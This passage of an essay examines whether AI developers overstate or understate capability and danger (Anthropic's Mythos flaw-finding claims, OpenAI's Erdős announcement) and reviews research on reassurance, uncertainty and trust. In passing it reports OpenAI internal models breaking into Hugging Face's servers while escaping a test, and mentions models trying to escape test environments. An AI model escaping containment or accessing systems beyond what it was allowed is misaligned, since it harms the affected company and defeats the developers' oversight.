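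The claim of "thousands" still holds. By May the model had reported 6,202 high or critical flaws in open-source software, and 62.4% of those is about 3,900, assuming the flaws the firms reviewed resemble those they hadn't reviewed.

Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, also compared Anthropic's public records. Anthropic's main ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and 245 withdrawn ones, while its dashboard listed 421 as fixed. He thinks the withdrawals cast doubt on Anthropic's accuracy rate. They may, though a maintainer can also reject a real bug because the project doesn't treat it as a security problem. The low number of fixes is weaker evidence against Anthropic, because volunteers have to write most of them and some asked the company to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing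 the details. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

### What later models and events added

The most thorough outside review partly supports him. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), but Epoch AI couldn't tell whether it was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose far above their 2025 level in April and May, just as Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on them.

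The lead was also brief. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on the institute's expert exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, a difference within the margin of error, according to Slashdot. However, many early comparisons used tests that both models had nearly mastered, or an early version of Mythos. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version took over the simulated company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

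This helps explain why "a leap" and "incremental" both seemed reasonable. In February the institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, seven months of progress makes the tasks about 2.8 times longer (2^(7/4.7)). That is a large gain, but competitors could match it before the end of the year.

GPT-5.5's launch caused no cyber catastrophe, and some sceptics took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. It is some evidence about models of that strength, but GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits than the model Anthropic withheld. Anthropic's warning was also about what could happen if such abilities spread before defenders were ready. There would also be no catastrophe if withholding the model and fixing the flaws had worked. OpenAI's internal models later broke into Hugging Face, which showed that AI could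 attack a real company's servers. The institute's simulations couldn't show this. But those models were not Anthropic's, and they were escaping from a test rather than being used by a criminal.

Anthropic's claim about the model's exploit capabilities was fair. Its claim of thousands of serious flaws was a reasonable extrapolation from 198 reviews, and Anthropic acknowledged the uncertainty, though the model's severity ratings later proved too high. Anthropic had less support for presenting the model as a leap in finding flaws, since it hadn't separated the model's skill from the money spent on searching.

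Anthropic's warning that the harm "could be severe" can't be scored, because it has no probability or deadline and almost any outcome would fit it. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who thinks defenders should take Mythos seriously, told Scientific American that the expected harm was probably far below the worst cases, a view that is compatible with Anthropic's warning.

### The Erdős problems

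Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them still unsolved. In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" on the site and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew, and The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated it.

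GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom listed a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution, and he called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). Weil deleted the post.

This was a clear overstatement of capability. OpenAI's staff had the evidence in front of them, because GPT-5 had found the papers containing the solutions. An earlier post about one of the problems had even joked that GPT-5 solved it by realising that someone had solved it 20 years before. Weil may have misunderstood Sellke, but the definition of overstatement doesn't require dishonesty. He made no claim about danger. The correction also drew attention away from a useful ability, since finding a forgotten proof in an obscure paper can save a mathematician months.

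Seven months later, OpenAI had a real result on a question from Erdős, who had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this by finding an infinite family of better arrangements. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

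AI soon did produce new mathematics, but the later proof doesn't make Weil's claim true, because he was describing what GPT-5 had done with ten particular problems. If later models could make an earlier claim true, developers could announce almost any ability early and wait for a model that had it. People who relied on the claim in the meantime, such as a university deciding whether to buy GPT-5 for its mathematicians, would still have been misled.

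### Why three cases don't give a rate

One of these three announcements contained a clear overstatement, but three are too few to show how often developers overstate. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1% to 91%. The rate also depends on whether you count announcements or claims. The three announcements made five separate claims about capability or danger, so you could equally report one in five.

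These cases aren't a random sample, either. They are famous because people argued about them, and people argue most about astonishing or frightening claims. A developer that leaves a worrying result out of a system card attracts no attention, so a list of famous cases will contain few understatements. Some of the cases also involve the same company or person. OpenAI made two of the announcements, and Dario Amodei was its research director when it held back GPT-2, seven years before his own company held back Mythos.

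A fair study would start from a complete list of launch posts, system cards and executives' public statements from every major developer over a fixed period. Researchers would draw claims from the list at random and write their scoring rules before looking at any outcomes. Two people would score each claim separately, ideally with the company's name hidden. They would check every claim after the same interval and report how many they couldn't score. If the true rate of overstatement were around 20%, estimating it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 250 claims (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246), or more if many of them came from the same announcements.

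Getting the developers' evidence would be harder than collecting their claims. Researchers could catch a post like Weil's from public records alone, because a colleague had already described the result accurately. They would need a company's internal test records from the day of its announcement to catch it understating a result it never published.

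## When reassurance backfires

Reassurance sometimes leaves people more worried or less trusting than silence would have. Much of the experimental work on this concerns mobile-phone radiation, because health authorities tend to say that nobody has established any harm below the legal limits while still recommending precautions. An AI company does something similar when it calls a model low-risk but declines to release it.

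### Precautions against mobile-phone radiation

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, reported what they believed were the first experiments on how news of precautions affects people's sense of risk. In one, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck each read one of four short texts, all of which said that an international commission considered the current exposure limits adequate. One version mentioned no precautions. The other three each mentioned one: the commission's advice to keep exposure as low as possible, local demands to keep phone masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make some limits ten times stricter. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt by "electrosmog" on a scale from 1 to 7.

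People who read about a precaution felt more threatened. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three precautions and narrowly missed significance for the third, advice to minimise exposure. For the three precaution groups combined, the published statistics imply a *d* of about 0.5, a medium effect. Two of the precautions came from local communities or the Swiss government, so precautions taken by others may also weaken a speaker's reassurance.

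Half the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether the protection was sufficient, but this made no detectable difference. Perhaps people pay more attention to what others do about a risk than to a remark about uncertainty, though Wiedemann and Schütz suspected that the single sentence they used was too weak to have an effect.

Their other experiment had only 84 participants. Some of them read that local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where phone masts go. Reading this lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health, again with a *d* of about 0.5, but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Perceived threat also rose, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

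Later research points to a smaller effect. *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) covers 27 studies, 14 of them about precautions. In the pooled results, information about precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by a Hedges' *g* of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and of masts by 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24). Both effects are small; Hedges' *g* is *d* corrected for small samples. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) describes the results on trust as inconsistent.

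The effect may also be weaker outside universities. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, tested 1,717 Australians, using quotas for age, gender and region. One group read nothing, one read that the existing limits were safe, and one read the same safety text plus advice such as using a headset. The three groups' risk ratings did not differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that the advice backfired or that the safety text alone reassured people.

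Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft also tried to improve the advice. They told some people that it was only meant to give already worried people something to do, which had no effect. They told others why the precautions reduce exposure, and these people then thought phones were more dangerous for anyone who took no precautions (*d* = 0.33). Explaining well why a precaution works apparently can make the risk seem greater, but this explanation was also much the longest text, and length alone may make a subject seem serious.

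A rise in perceived risk may not harm people. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses*, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018) gave 137 people a text about Wi-Fi, then sat them next to a fake Wi-Fi router. Those whose text included precautions reported no more symptoms than the rest. In his doctoral thesis, *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (2018), Böhmert concluded that the rise in perceived risk was too small to have further effects, but left open whether this holds for other risks.

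### Advice that people can use

Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) reported a larger experiment in *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, with 1,040 people in Germany and 1,129 in Greece. Everybody read a basic text saying there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits, although some uncertainty remained. One group also read practical advice on reducing exposure while using a phone. Another read the advice and an explanation that precaution means acting before anyone has proved a risk, whereas prevention means acting against an established one. The researchers hoped this explanation would make the advice seem less contradictory and so less worrying.

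| Compared with the basic text | Practical advice | Advice plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about radiation from phones and masts | No significant change | Higher (*d* = 0.19) |
| Perceived danger if you take no precautions | Higher (*d* = 0.27) | Higher (*d* = 0.28) |
| Perceived danger if you take precautions | No significant change | Higher (*d* = 0.13) |
| Trust in radiation authorities | No significant change | No significant change |
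| Confidence that you can reduce your exposure | Higher (*d* = 0.37) | Higher (*d* = 0.37) |

Practical advice had roughly the effects a health authority would want. People thought phones more dangerous if used carelessly and felt more able to protect themselves, but were no more worried overall. Adding the explanation brought no benefit and may have done some harm. People who read both were significantly more worried than those who read only the basic text, but not significantly more than those who read the advice without the explanation, so the explanation itself may not be the cause. The 2025 study by Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues, with 1,448 people in the same two countries, also suggests that practical advice is fairly harmless. In that study, the advice raised only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany.

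Precautions backfired in Innsbruck but hardly at all in these later studies, perhaps because the precautions were of different kinds. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues point out that many earlier experiments described institutional measures, such as stricter limits, while recent ones mostly described things people can do themselves. Reading that the Swiss government has tightened its limits may leave people feeling dependent on others' decisions, whereas they can buy a headset themselves. The rise in people's confidence fits this explanation. But nobody has compared the two kinds of precaution in one experiment, and the studies also had different participants and took place about twenty years apart.

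If the explanation is right, it is bad news for AI developers, because most of their precautions are institutional steps, such as delaying a training run or restricting access to a model, that members of the public can't take themselves.

The same experiment suggests that companies shouldn't expect too much from better wording. Greek participants were far more worried than German ones whichever text they read (*d* = 1.19), a gap about six times the largest effect any text had on worry.

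### Monitoring stored carbon dioxide

Some power stations and factories can capture their carbon dioxide and store it deep underground, where operators monitor it for leaks. In 2011, Selma L'Orange Seigo and colleagues tested whether telling people about this monitoring reassures them. People who received more detailed information about monitoring thought storage was riskier and less beneficial than people who received only basic information, according to *The effect of monitoring complexity on stakeholder acceptance of CO2 geological storage* (2024). *On the Organisation of Translation* (2022) cites this as one of only two earlier studies of how monitoring affects people's view of storage, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

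A system card is still a close parallel. Someone who has never imagined that a model might try to escape its test environment could learn of the possibility from a page about how the company would stop it. Even if the safeguards were excellent, the reader might reasonably come away more worried. A developer that cut the page to keep readers calm would be hiding information that regulators and researchers need. It would do better to put a short summary before the detail.

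### Warnings about AI health advice

Telling people that something is risky and telling them what to do about it can have separate effects. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of telling people about risks in an experiment on chatbots and health information with 500 American adults. A comparison group of 116 saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 went through a series of cards, each describing a risk, giving an example of a bad answer to a health question and explaining what was wrong with it.

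The cards lowered people's trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (*d* = −0.45, 95% CI −0.66 to −0.24). Cards about health-specific risks lowered it more than cards about AI's general risks. But people became no more confident about deciding when to use AI. Their average confidence rating fell from 3.97 to 3.85, a difference that could be due to chance. Explaining how models come to make such errors didn't raise their confidence either.

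Many participants wrote that they would now be more careful and check important answers, but they rarely said what they would check or how. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages work better when they come with information about how to respond. Their own experiment didn't test this for AI, because no group received instructions. Researchers could next give half the participants a rule such as "ask a pharmacist before you change a dose" and see whether their confidence and decisions improve.

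This is the only one of these experiments about AI, but it doesn't fully match a company's announcement. The researchers measured trust in chatbots, not in the companies that make them, and participants had no reason to suspect that the warnings were a sales pitch.

### British assurances about beef

Experiments measure what people think a few minutes after reading a text. Two disasters show what can happen to a reassurance over years.

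In 1986, British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. An expert group led by Richard Southwood reported in 1989 that the risk to humans was remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. That year the government banned the organs most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. In May 1990, after a pet cat died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of cameras. The chief medical officer said everybody could eat beef safely.

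On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. This form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

The BSE Inquiry, a public investigation chaired by Lord Phillips, reported in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed that the risk to humans was remote and were anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry nevertheless called their "campaign of reassurance" a mistake. When people learned that BSE had probably spread to humans, they felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

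The ministers were sincere, but they still understated the danger by the definition of understatement used for AI developers. Their evidence supported something like "the risk is probably very small, as long as slaughterhouses remove the dangerous parts, and we could be wrong". "Beef is safe" left out the condition and the doubt.

The omission also did practical harm. The inquiry found that the government had failed to convey the possible risk to the people who had to carry out and enforce its precautions. In 1995, inspectors found slaughterhouses still leaving pieces of spinal cord in carcasses. People have little reason to follow a rule carefully if they believe the danger it guards against is imaginary. The staff who maintain an AI company's safeguards could likewise conclude from their employer's calm announcements that the danger isn't real.

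### "No immediate" effect at Fukushima

After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Chief Cabinet Secretary Yukio Edano repeatedly told the public that the radiation would have no "immediate" effect on health. The government's own investigation committee later criticised the phrase because listeners could take it to mean either that they needn't worry or that the harm would come later. Parents needed to know which he meant to decide whether to let their children play outside.

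The phrase has proved true so far. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it could directly attribute to radiation. Edano's wording failed because people couldn't tell what he was ruling out. He could have given the measured dose, compared it with the dose at which doctors see effects, and said what would make him change the advice.

After the 2011 tsunami, TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, referred to "core damage" and didn't confirm until May that fuel had melted down. Within days of the tsunami it had estimated that 55% of one reactor's core was damaged. In 2016 it admitted that its own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the core. An investigation commissioned by TEPCO found that Masataka Shimizu, its president at the time of the accident, had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".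 Naomi Hirose, president by 2016, accepted that this amounted to a cover-up.

Neither case can show how much trust officials lost through their wording alone. The Japanese public also saw reactor buildings explode on television, and the British public learned that people were dying from something in their food. Both cases are also famous because the reassurance went wrong. People rarely remember the routine reassurances that turned out to be right.

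### When reassurance is likely to fail

Reassurance works less well when people see someone act as if the danger were real. The Innsbruck experiments support this, as do earlier interviews quoted by Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft. One participant found it "quite contradictory" to say there was no evidence of risk and then advise caution. Another was sure that the authorities knew more than they admitted. But the contradiction may matter less than these comments suggest. In the 2026 study, Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues found that people thought the text with practical advice was more consistent than the text without it (*d* = 0.23). People don't seem to see a small precaution they can take themselves as an admission that the danger is real.

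Lack of control is the most plausible explanation for why news of institutional measures worries people more than practical advice does. It would also explain why participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment lost trust in AI without becoming surer of what to do. But this explanation relies on comparisons between different studies, which are weaker evidence than a direct test.

Reassurance can also backfire when it lacks evidence, though the experiments support this explanation least. The Australians who read a bare assurance about exposure limits didn't become more worried, and the extra detail about carbon dioxide monitoring made matters worse. Evidence may do little to calm people at the time, but it matters later, when they want to know whether the speaker had grounds for the assurance. British ministers could cite experts who thought the risk remote, but nobody had evidence that people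 could eat infected tissue safely.

Finally, later events can prove a reassurance wrong. After the 1996 announcement, people lost confidence in official statements about other risks as well as about beef. An unqualified promise such as "beef is safe" is especially risky because a single human case contradicts it. "We think the risk is very small, but we can't rule it out" would have been consistent with the later news, though fewer people might have found it comforting in 1990.

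### Two phrases that AI companies use

The table applies these conditions to "withheld as a precaution" and "no immediate threat". Anthropic gave the first kind of explanation for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, and the second phrase comes from the joint statement on cryptography.

| Condition | "Withheld as a precaution" | "No immediate threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody's actions contradict the words | Only if the company also says that the risk is low. | Yes. The NSA and the companies themselves were hurrying to replace old encryption. |
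| Listeners can't assess the evidence | True unless outside testers examine the model and publish what they find. | True for everyone without access to the secret findings. |
| Listeners have no control | Mostly true, although software owners can install fixes. | Partly true. System owners can upgrade but don't know which method is weak. |
| Events could overturn the claim | A rival could release a similar model without any harm following. | Somebody could carry out a practical attack sooner than expected. |

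Telling people that a model was "withheld as a precaution" warns them that it is dangerous and reassures them that the company is handling it. The radiation experiments suggest that the warning would slightly outweigh the reassurance, leaving the average reader a little more worried if the pooled effect of about 0.17 carried over. The effect could easily be larger for AI, since most people have used phones uneventfully for decades but have no experience with a model they can't use.

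A company could make its announcement of a delay more useful by saying what the delay is for and what others should do in the meantime. "We are withholding this model for three months so that software makers can fix the flaws it found. Please install updates promptly" gives readers a reason, an end date and a task. Outsiders can also check whether the company keeps its promise.

"No immediate threat" has the same flaw as Edano's phrase. A bank's security chief could take it to mean that the upgrade can wait for next year's budget, or that the threat begins next year. The word "immediate" is accurate if the companies think a practical attack is some way off, but then they should say roughly how far. If they believed that nobody could use the flaws within a year but were unsure after that, they could write: "We don't expect anyone to be able to use these flaws in the next twelve months. We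 can't say the same about later years, so organisations should upgrade within the next twelve months. Individuals only need to keep their devices updated." This wouldn't tell an attacker how to exploit a flaw. A company should only give the twelve-month figure if it is confident in it.

### When reassurance works

Reassurance can work when people know in advance what a good result would mean. In a New Zealand trial, Keith Petrie and colleagues (2007) studied 92 patients with chest pain who were about to have an exercise test of the heart. Some received a leaflet and a short talk about what a normal result means. When the result was normal, these patients were more reassured than those who had received only the standard information, and the difference lasted at least a month.

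This is another reason for an AI developer to publish, before it tests a model, which scores would count as dangerous. The comparison has limits, because a patient has a personal relationship with their doctor. The doctor also gains little from a particular result, while the developer wants to sell the model.

Researchers studying phone radiation could reasonably treat extra worry as a harm, because after decades of study nobody has established that radiation below the legal limits harms people. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft contrast this with smoking, where making people more worried is a sensible goal. Worry about AI can also be reasonable, since models have already broken into a real company's servers and the developers themselves say that worse is possible. If a company holds back a model because tests showed that it could attack computer systems, readers who become more concerned have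 understood the announcement correctly.

Experiments on messages about AI would therefore do better to measure whether people's concern ends up closer to what the evidence supports, not only whether the message calms them. Zhou and colleagues came close to doing this. In their comparison group, the people who knew least about how AI works trusted it most. The risk cards brought the trust of people with similarly little knowledge closer to that of better-informed participants, so their loss of trust was probably an improvement.

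## How certainty, admitted doubt and later corrections affect trust

A developer that announces a model early will often have to correct what it said. WHO's advice to announce early assumes that people will forgive a correction they were told to expect. Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic mostly support this assumption, although they were about vaccines and health statistics, not AI.

### A vaccine that worked less well than announced

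In November 2020, before most people had heard how well the new vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government health official announcing a vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Some heard the official confirm that the vaccine was "60% effective", would very probably work for them, and would let the government lift restrictions. The rest heard that it was "between 50% and 70% effective" and that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. The official also told this second group that there might be things nobody knew yet, and said only that the government "may" be able to lift restrictions.

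Everyone then imagined reading the most reliable research a week later and learning that the vaccine was nearer 40% effective.

At first, people who heard the official admit doubt and people who heard the confident version trusted the official almost equally (*d* = 0.01, 95% CI −0.21 to 0.22) and were equally willing to take the vaccine. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap of *d* = 0.34 (0.12 to 0.55).

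Willingness to take the vaccine also fell further after the confident version, but the remaining gap between the groups (*d* = 0.20) could be due to chance. People seem to have blamed the official more than the vaccine. If AI users react the same way, a company that overpromises might keep its customers, but fewer might believe its next announcement.

The official who gave the range was also wrong, because 40% lies outside it. People may have been more forgiving because 40% is closer to 50% than to 60%, or because the official had warned them about unknowns. The confident official had also made a bigger promise about restrictions. Because the two announcements differed in all these ways, the experiment can't show how much the range itself helped.

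In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns came closer to isolating the effect of giving a range. They surveyed 2,165 UK residents in December 2020. All the groups they compared saw a central estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's effectiveness or safety. Some also saw a range, and others saw a range with an explanation of why nobody could give an exact figure. Later in the survey, an update put the figure at the pessimistic end of that range.

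Giving a range didn't initially make people less willing to take the vaccine. After the update, those who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing than those who had seen only the central estimate. The result for safety was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance, perhaps because 6 serious side effects in 10,000 people sounds much like 2 in 10,000. People who had seen a range were also more likely to say that they had expected the update, as WHO's advice assumes. The explanation added little, so a developer could get most of the benefit by adding a few words to give a range. But Stedtnitz and her co-authors didn't measure trust in the speaker.

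Other fields give mixed results. Batteux and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned of a terrorist attack and then judged the intelligence forecasts made before it. Participants found forecasters who had admitted uncertainty more credible and less to blame. An experiment on geological forecasts found no clear difference.

The vaccine experiments have several limits. Batteux and colleagues recruited people through an online panel, and 71% of them were women. Participants only imagined the week between the announcement and the correction, so they had no time to forget what the official had said. The vaccine also turned out to be worse than the official had announced. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its safeguards failed more often than it had said, but not if it had warned of a danger that turned out to be small.

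### Numerical ranges and vague words

The way a speaker admits doubt also affects trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave a single estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third replaced the range with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

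| Compared with a single figure | Numerical range | Vague words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | No significant change (*d* = −0.17) | Lower (*d* = −0.75) |
| Trust in the writers of the report | No significant change (*d* = 0.02) | Lower (*d* = −0.28) |

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people and found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in a number, but not in its source. This reaction is sensible because people should rely less on an imprecise number but have no reason to think worse of someone who admits the imprecision.

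Readers also learned less from the vague version. They could see from the range that the unemployment estimate was good to within about 5%, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" could mean almost anything, so those who distrusted that number may have been right. When van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test, vague words again lowered trust in the number but no longer lowered trust in the source, so the damage to the speaker's reputation is less certain.

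Halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was, so a developer can't assume readers will notice how wide a range is. If a test doesn't rule out that a model is dangerous, the developer should also say so in words.

These findings probably apply best to measured capabilities. A developer can calculate a range for a model's success rate in simulated attacks, but not for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which experts disagree about enormously. According to earlier research reviewed by Stedtnitz and her co-authors, people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts.

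People also react badly to uncertainty when the speaker seems not to know what will happen. Batteux and colleagues cite an experiment on an imaginary pandemic in which officials' statements such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be" lowered trust and willingness to take a vaccine immediately. So a developer that admits doubt about a danger may well lose trust at once, though the British participants in Batteux and colleagues' own experiment showed no such reaction.

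### What openness costs a company with something to sell

A speaker can be open about a product's faults as well as about how much is still unknown. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague messages with specific ones in experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. A vague message might call a vaccine's side effects "acceptable", while specific messages disclosed either good or bad features of the vaccine.

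Openness about a vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen acknowledges that politicians who want to end a pandemic quickly have an incentive to play down bad news. He argues that hesitancy caused by honest information is "reason-based", so officials can still explain why the vaccine is worth taking. He also thinks openness helps later, when the authorities need people to take another dose or face the next health crisis.

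An AI company faces a harder version of this choice because it loses sales when people hesitate. It would probably sell more by reporting good results precisely and omitting bad ones than by offering vague reassurance. Such reassurance gained the health authorities nothing, but Aarhus University reports that specific facts about a vaccine raised support for it when they were positive or neutral.

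Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer loses 5 of every 100 customers if it discloses a flaw, and 20 if it stays silent and the flaw comes out later. If the probability of the flaw coming out is *p*, a silent developer loses an average of 20*p* customers, which is less than 5 whenever *p* is below 25%. A developer that cared only about sales would therefore disclose the flaws its users were likely to find and hide the rest. Independent testing raises *p*, which gives such a developer more reason to disclose flaws. The calculation leaves out the harm a flaw may do to people, which is the best reason to disclose it.

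It is also uncertain whether candour benefits a developer later. In *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025) showed Germans ten real statements that scientists had made about COVID-19. Eight of the statements had turned out to be correct in one version, and only two in the other. Seeing mostly wrong statements lowered trust in scientists (*d* = 0.74 in a pilot test), but the researchers found no evidence that lower trust made people less willing to keep their distance, wear masks or take a vaccine. The experiment changed trust only briefly, and lasting distrust might matter more. Still, people could go on using a chatbot because it works while ignoring everything its developer says about safety, so steady sales after an overstatement wouldn't show that people still trust the developer.

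People also do not always recognise openness. Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked 763 vaccine-hesitant people in Germany to rank four messages by how trustworthy they seemed. Of these, 28.3% gave the top rank to the message that stated both benefits and harms as numbers of people affected, and 29.0% gave it to a message that stated only the vaccine's "90% effectiveness". Perhaps people found the simpler message clearer, or were used to official messages like it.

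Sceptical readers may trust a balanced message slightly more than a persuasive one when they see only one of the two. In a British trial from April 2021, described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people read either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines or a balanced account of the evidence. Readers found the balanced version no less trustworthy overall. Those who began with neutral or negative views found it slightly more trustworthy, and a second study on nuclear power had similar results. None of these experiments tested a company describing its own product, so readers had less reason to suspect a sales pitch.

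### How much easier trust is to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that conflicts over risky technologies come more from distrust than from public ignorance. He thought that trust builds slowly and can be lost after a single mistake. He and his colleagues had asked people how each of 45 statements about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Some statements were good news, such as careful training of employees, and others were bad, such as falsified records.

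Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the answers. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07. Slovic's explanation was that bad news usually concerns a definite incident, whereas good news is often vague. When a nuclear plant or an AI model runs safely for a day, there is no incident to report.

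The experiment measured how people thought their trust would change, which may differ from how it would actually change. The bad news was also more extreme than the good news. Finding an employee drunk at work is shocking, and no ordinary good news about an employee is as striking. The gap might have been smaller with milder bad news.

Later researchers found that people's reactions to news depend heavily on what they already think. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that people who distrusted the nuclear industry saw both good and bad news about it as less positive than people who trusted it did. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reported a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views,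 but among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good news.

When people like an industry, good news can even affect their trust more than bad news does. Eiser and White report that when they set the same events in the drug industry instead of the nuclear industry, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. They also describe a survey on nuclear power that researchers happened to run shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. When the researchers contacted the same people afterwards, opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still largely predicted their new ones.

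The effect of news on trust also depends on whether it concerns a single event or a lasting policy. White and Eiser (2005) compared the two in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*. In their new experiment on nuclear managers, which used a scale from −3 to +3, a bad event moved trust by 1.55 points and a good event by 0.83. Bad and good policies moved it almost equally, by 1.68 and 1.69 points. The published statistics imply that only about 36 people took part, so these numbers are rough.

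If this holds for AI, a developer would gain more trust from a lasting practice, such as letting outsiders test every model before release, than from announcing one good test result. But the participants presumably believed the policies were real. AI companies write their own safety policies and can change them, so people may put little trust in a promise until they have seen the company keep it when doing so was expensive.

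In *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, Conchie and Burns (2008) tested how 393 student nurses reacted to open communication about risks at work. A lack of communication lowered the nurses' trust in those managing the risks more than open communication raised it. Perhaps the nurses regarded openness as part of the job. A developer that publishes a thorough system card might therefore receive little praise for it and still lose a good deal of trust if it stopped.

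### Why one failure can outweigh one success

Bad news can count more than good news even when people are unbiased. In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer is candid. The listener also believes that reassurances prove wrong 10% of the time when they come from candid developers and 40% of the time when they come from others.

If a reassurance proves wrong, Bayes' rule gives the listener's new belief that the developer is candid:

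0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.22 ≈ 27%

If the reassurance holds up, the new belief is:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.54 / 0.78 ≈ 69%

One failure lowers the probability that the developer is candid by 33 percentage points, while one success raises it by only 9. The difference arises because developers that aren't candid fail four times as often as candid ones but are still right 60% of the time. After one failure, the developer needs four successes in a row to bring the probability that it is candid back above 60%.

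The developer will usually gain a little trust and occasionally lose a lot, but trust need not decline over time. The listener expects a failure only 22% of the time, and the two possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, still average 60%.

Now suppose the developer gives a range and says it expects to revise its estimate. Revisions are then normal, even for candid developers. If candid developers revise such estimates 30% of the time and others 40% of the time, a revision is only slightly more likely to come from a developer that isn't candid, so the listener's belief that the developer is candid falls only to 53%.

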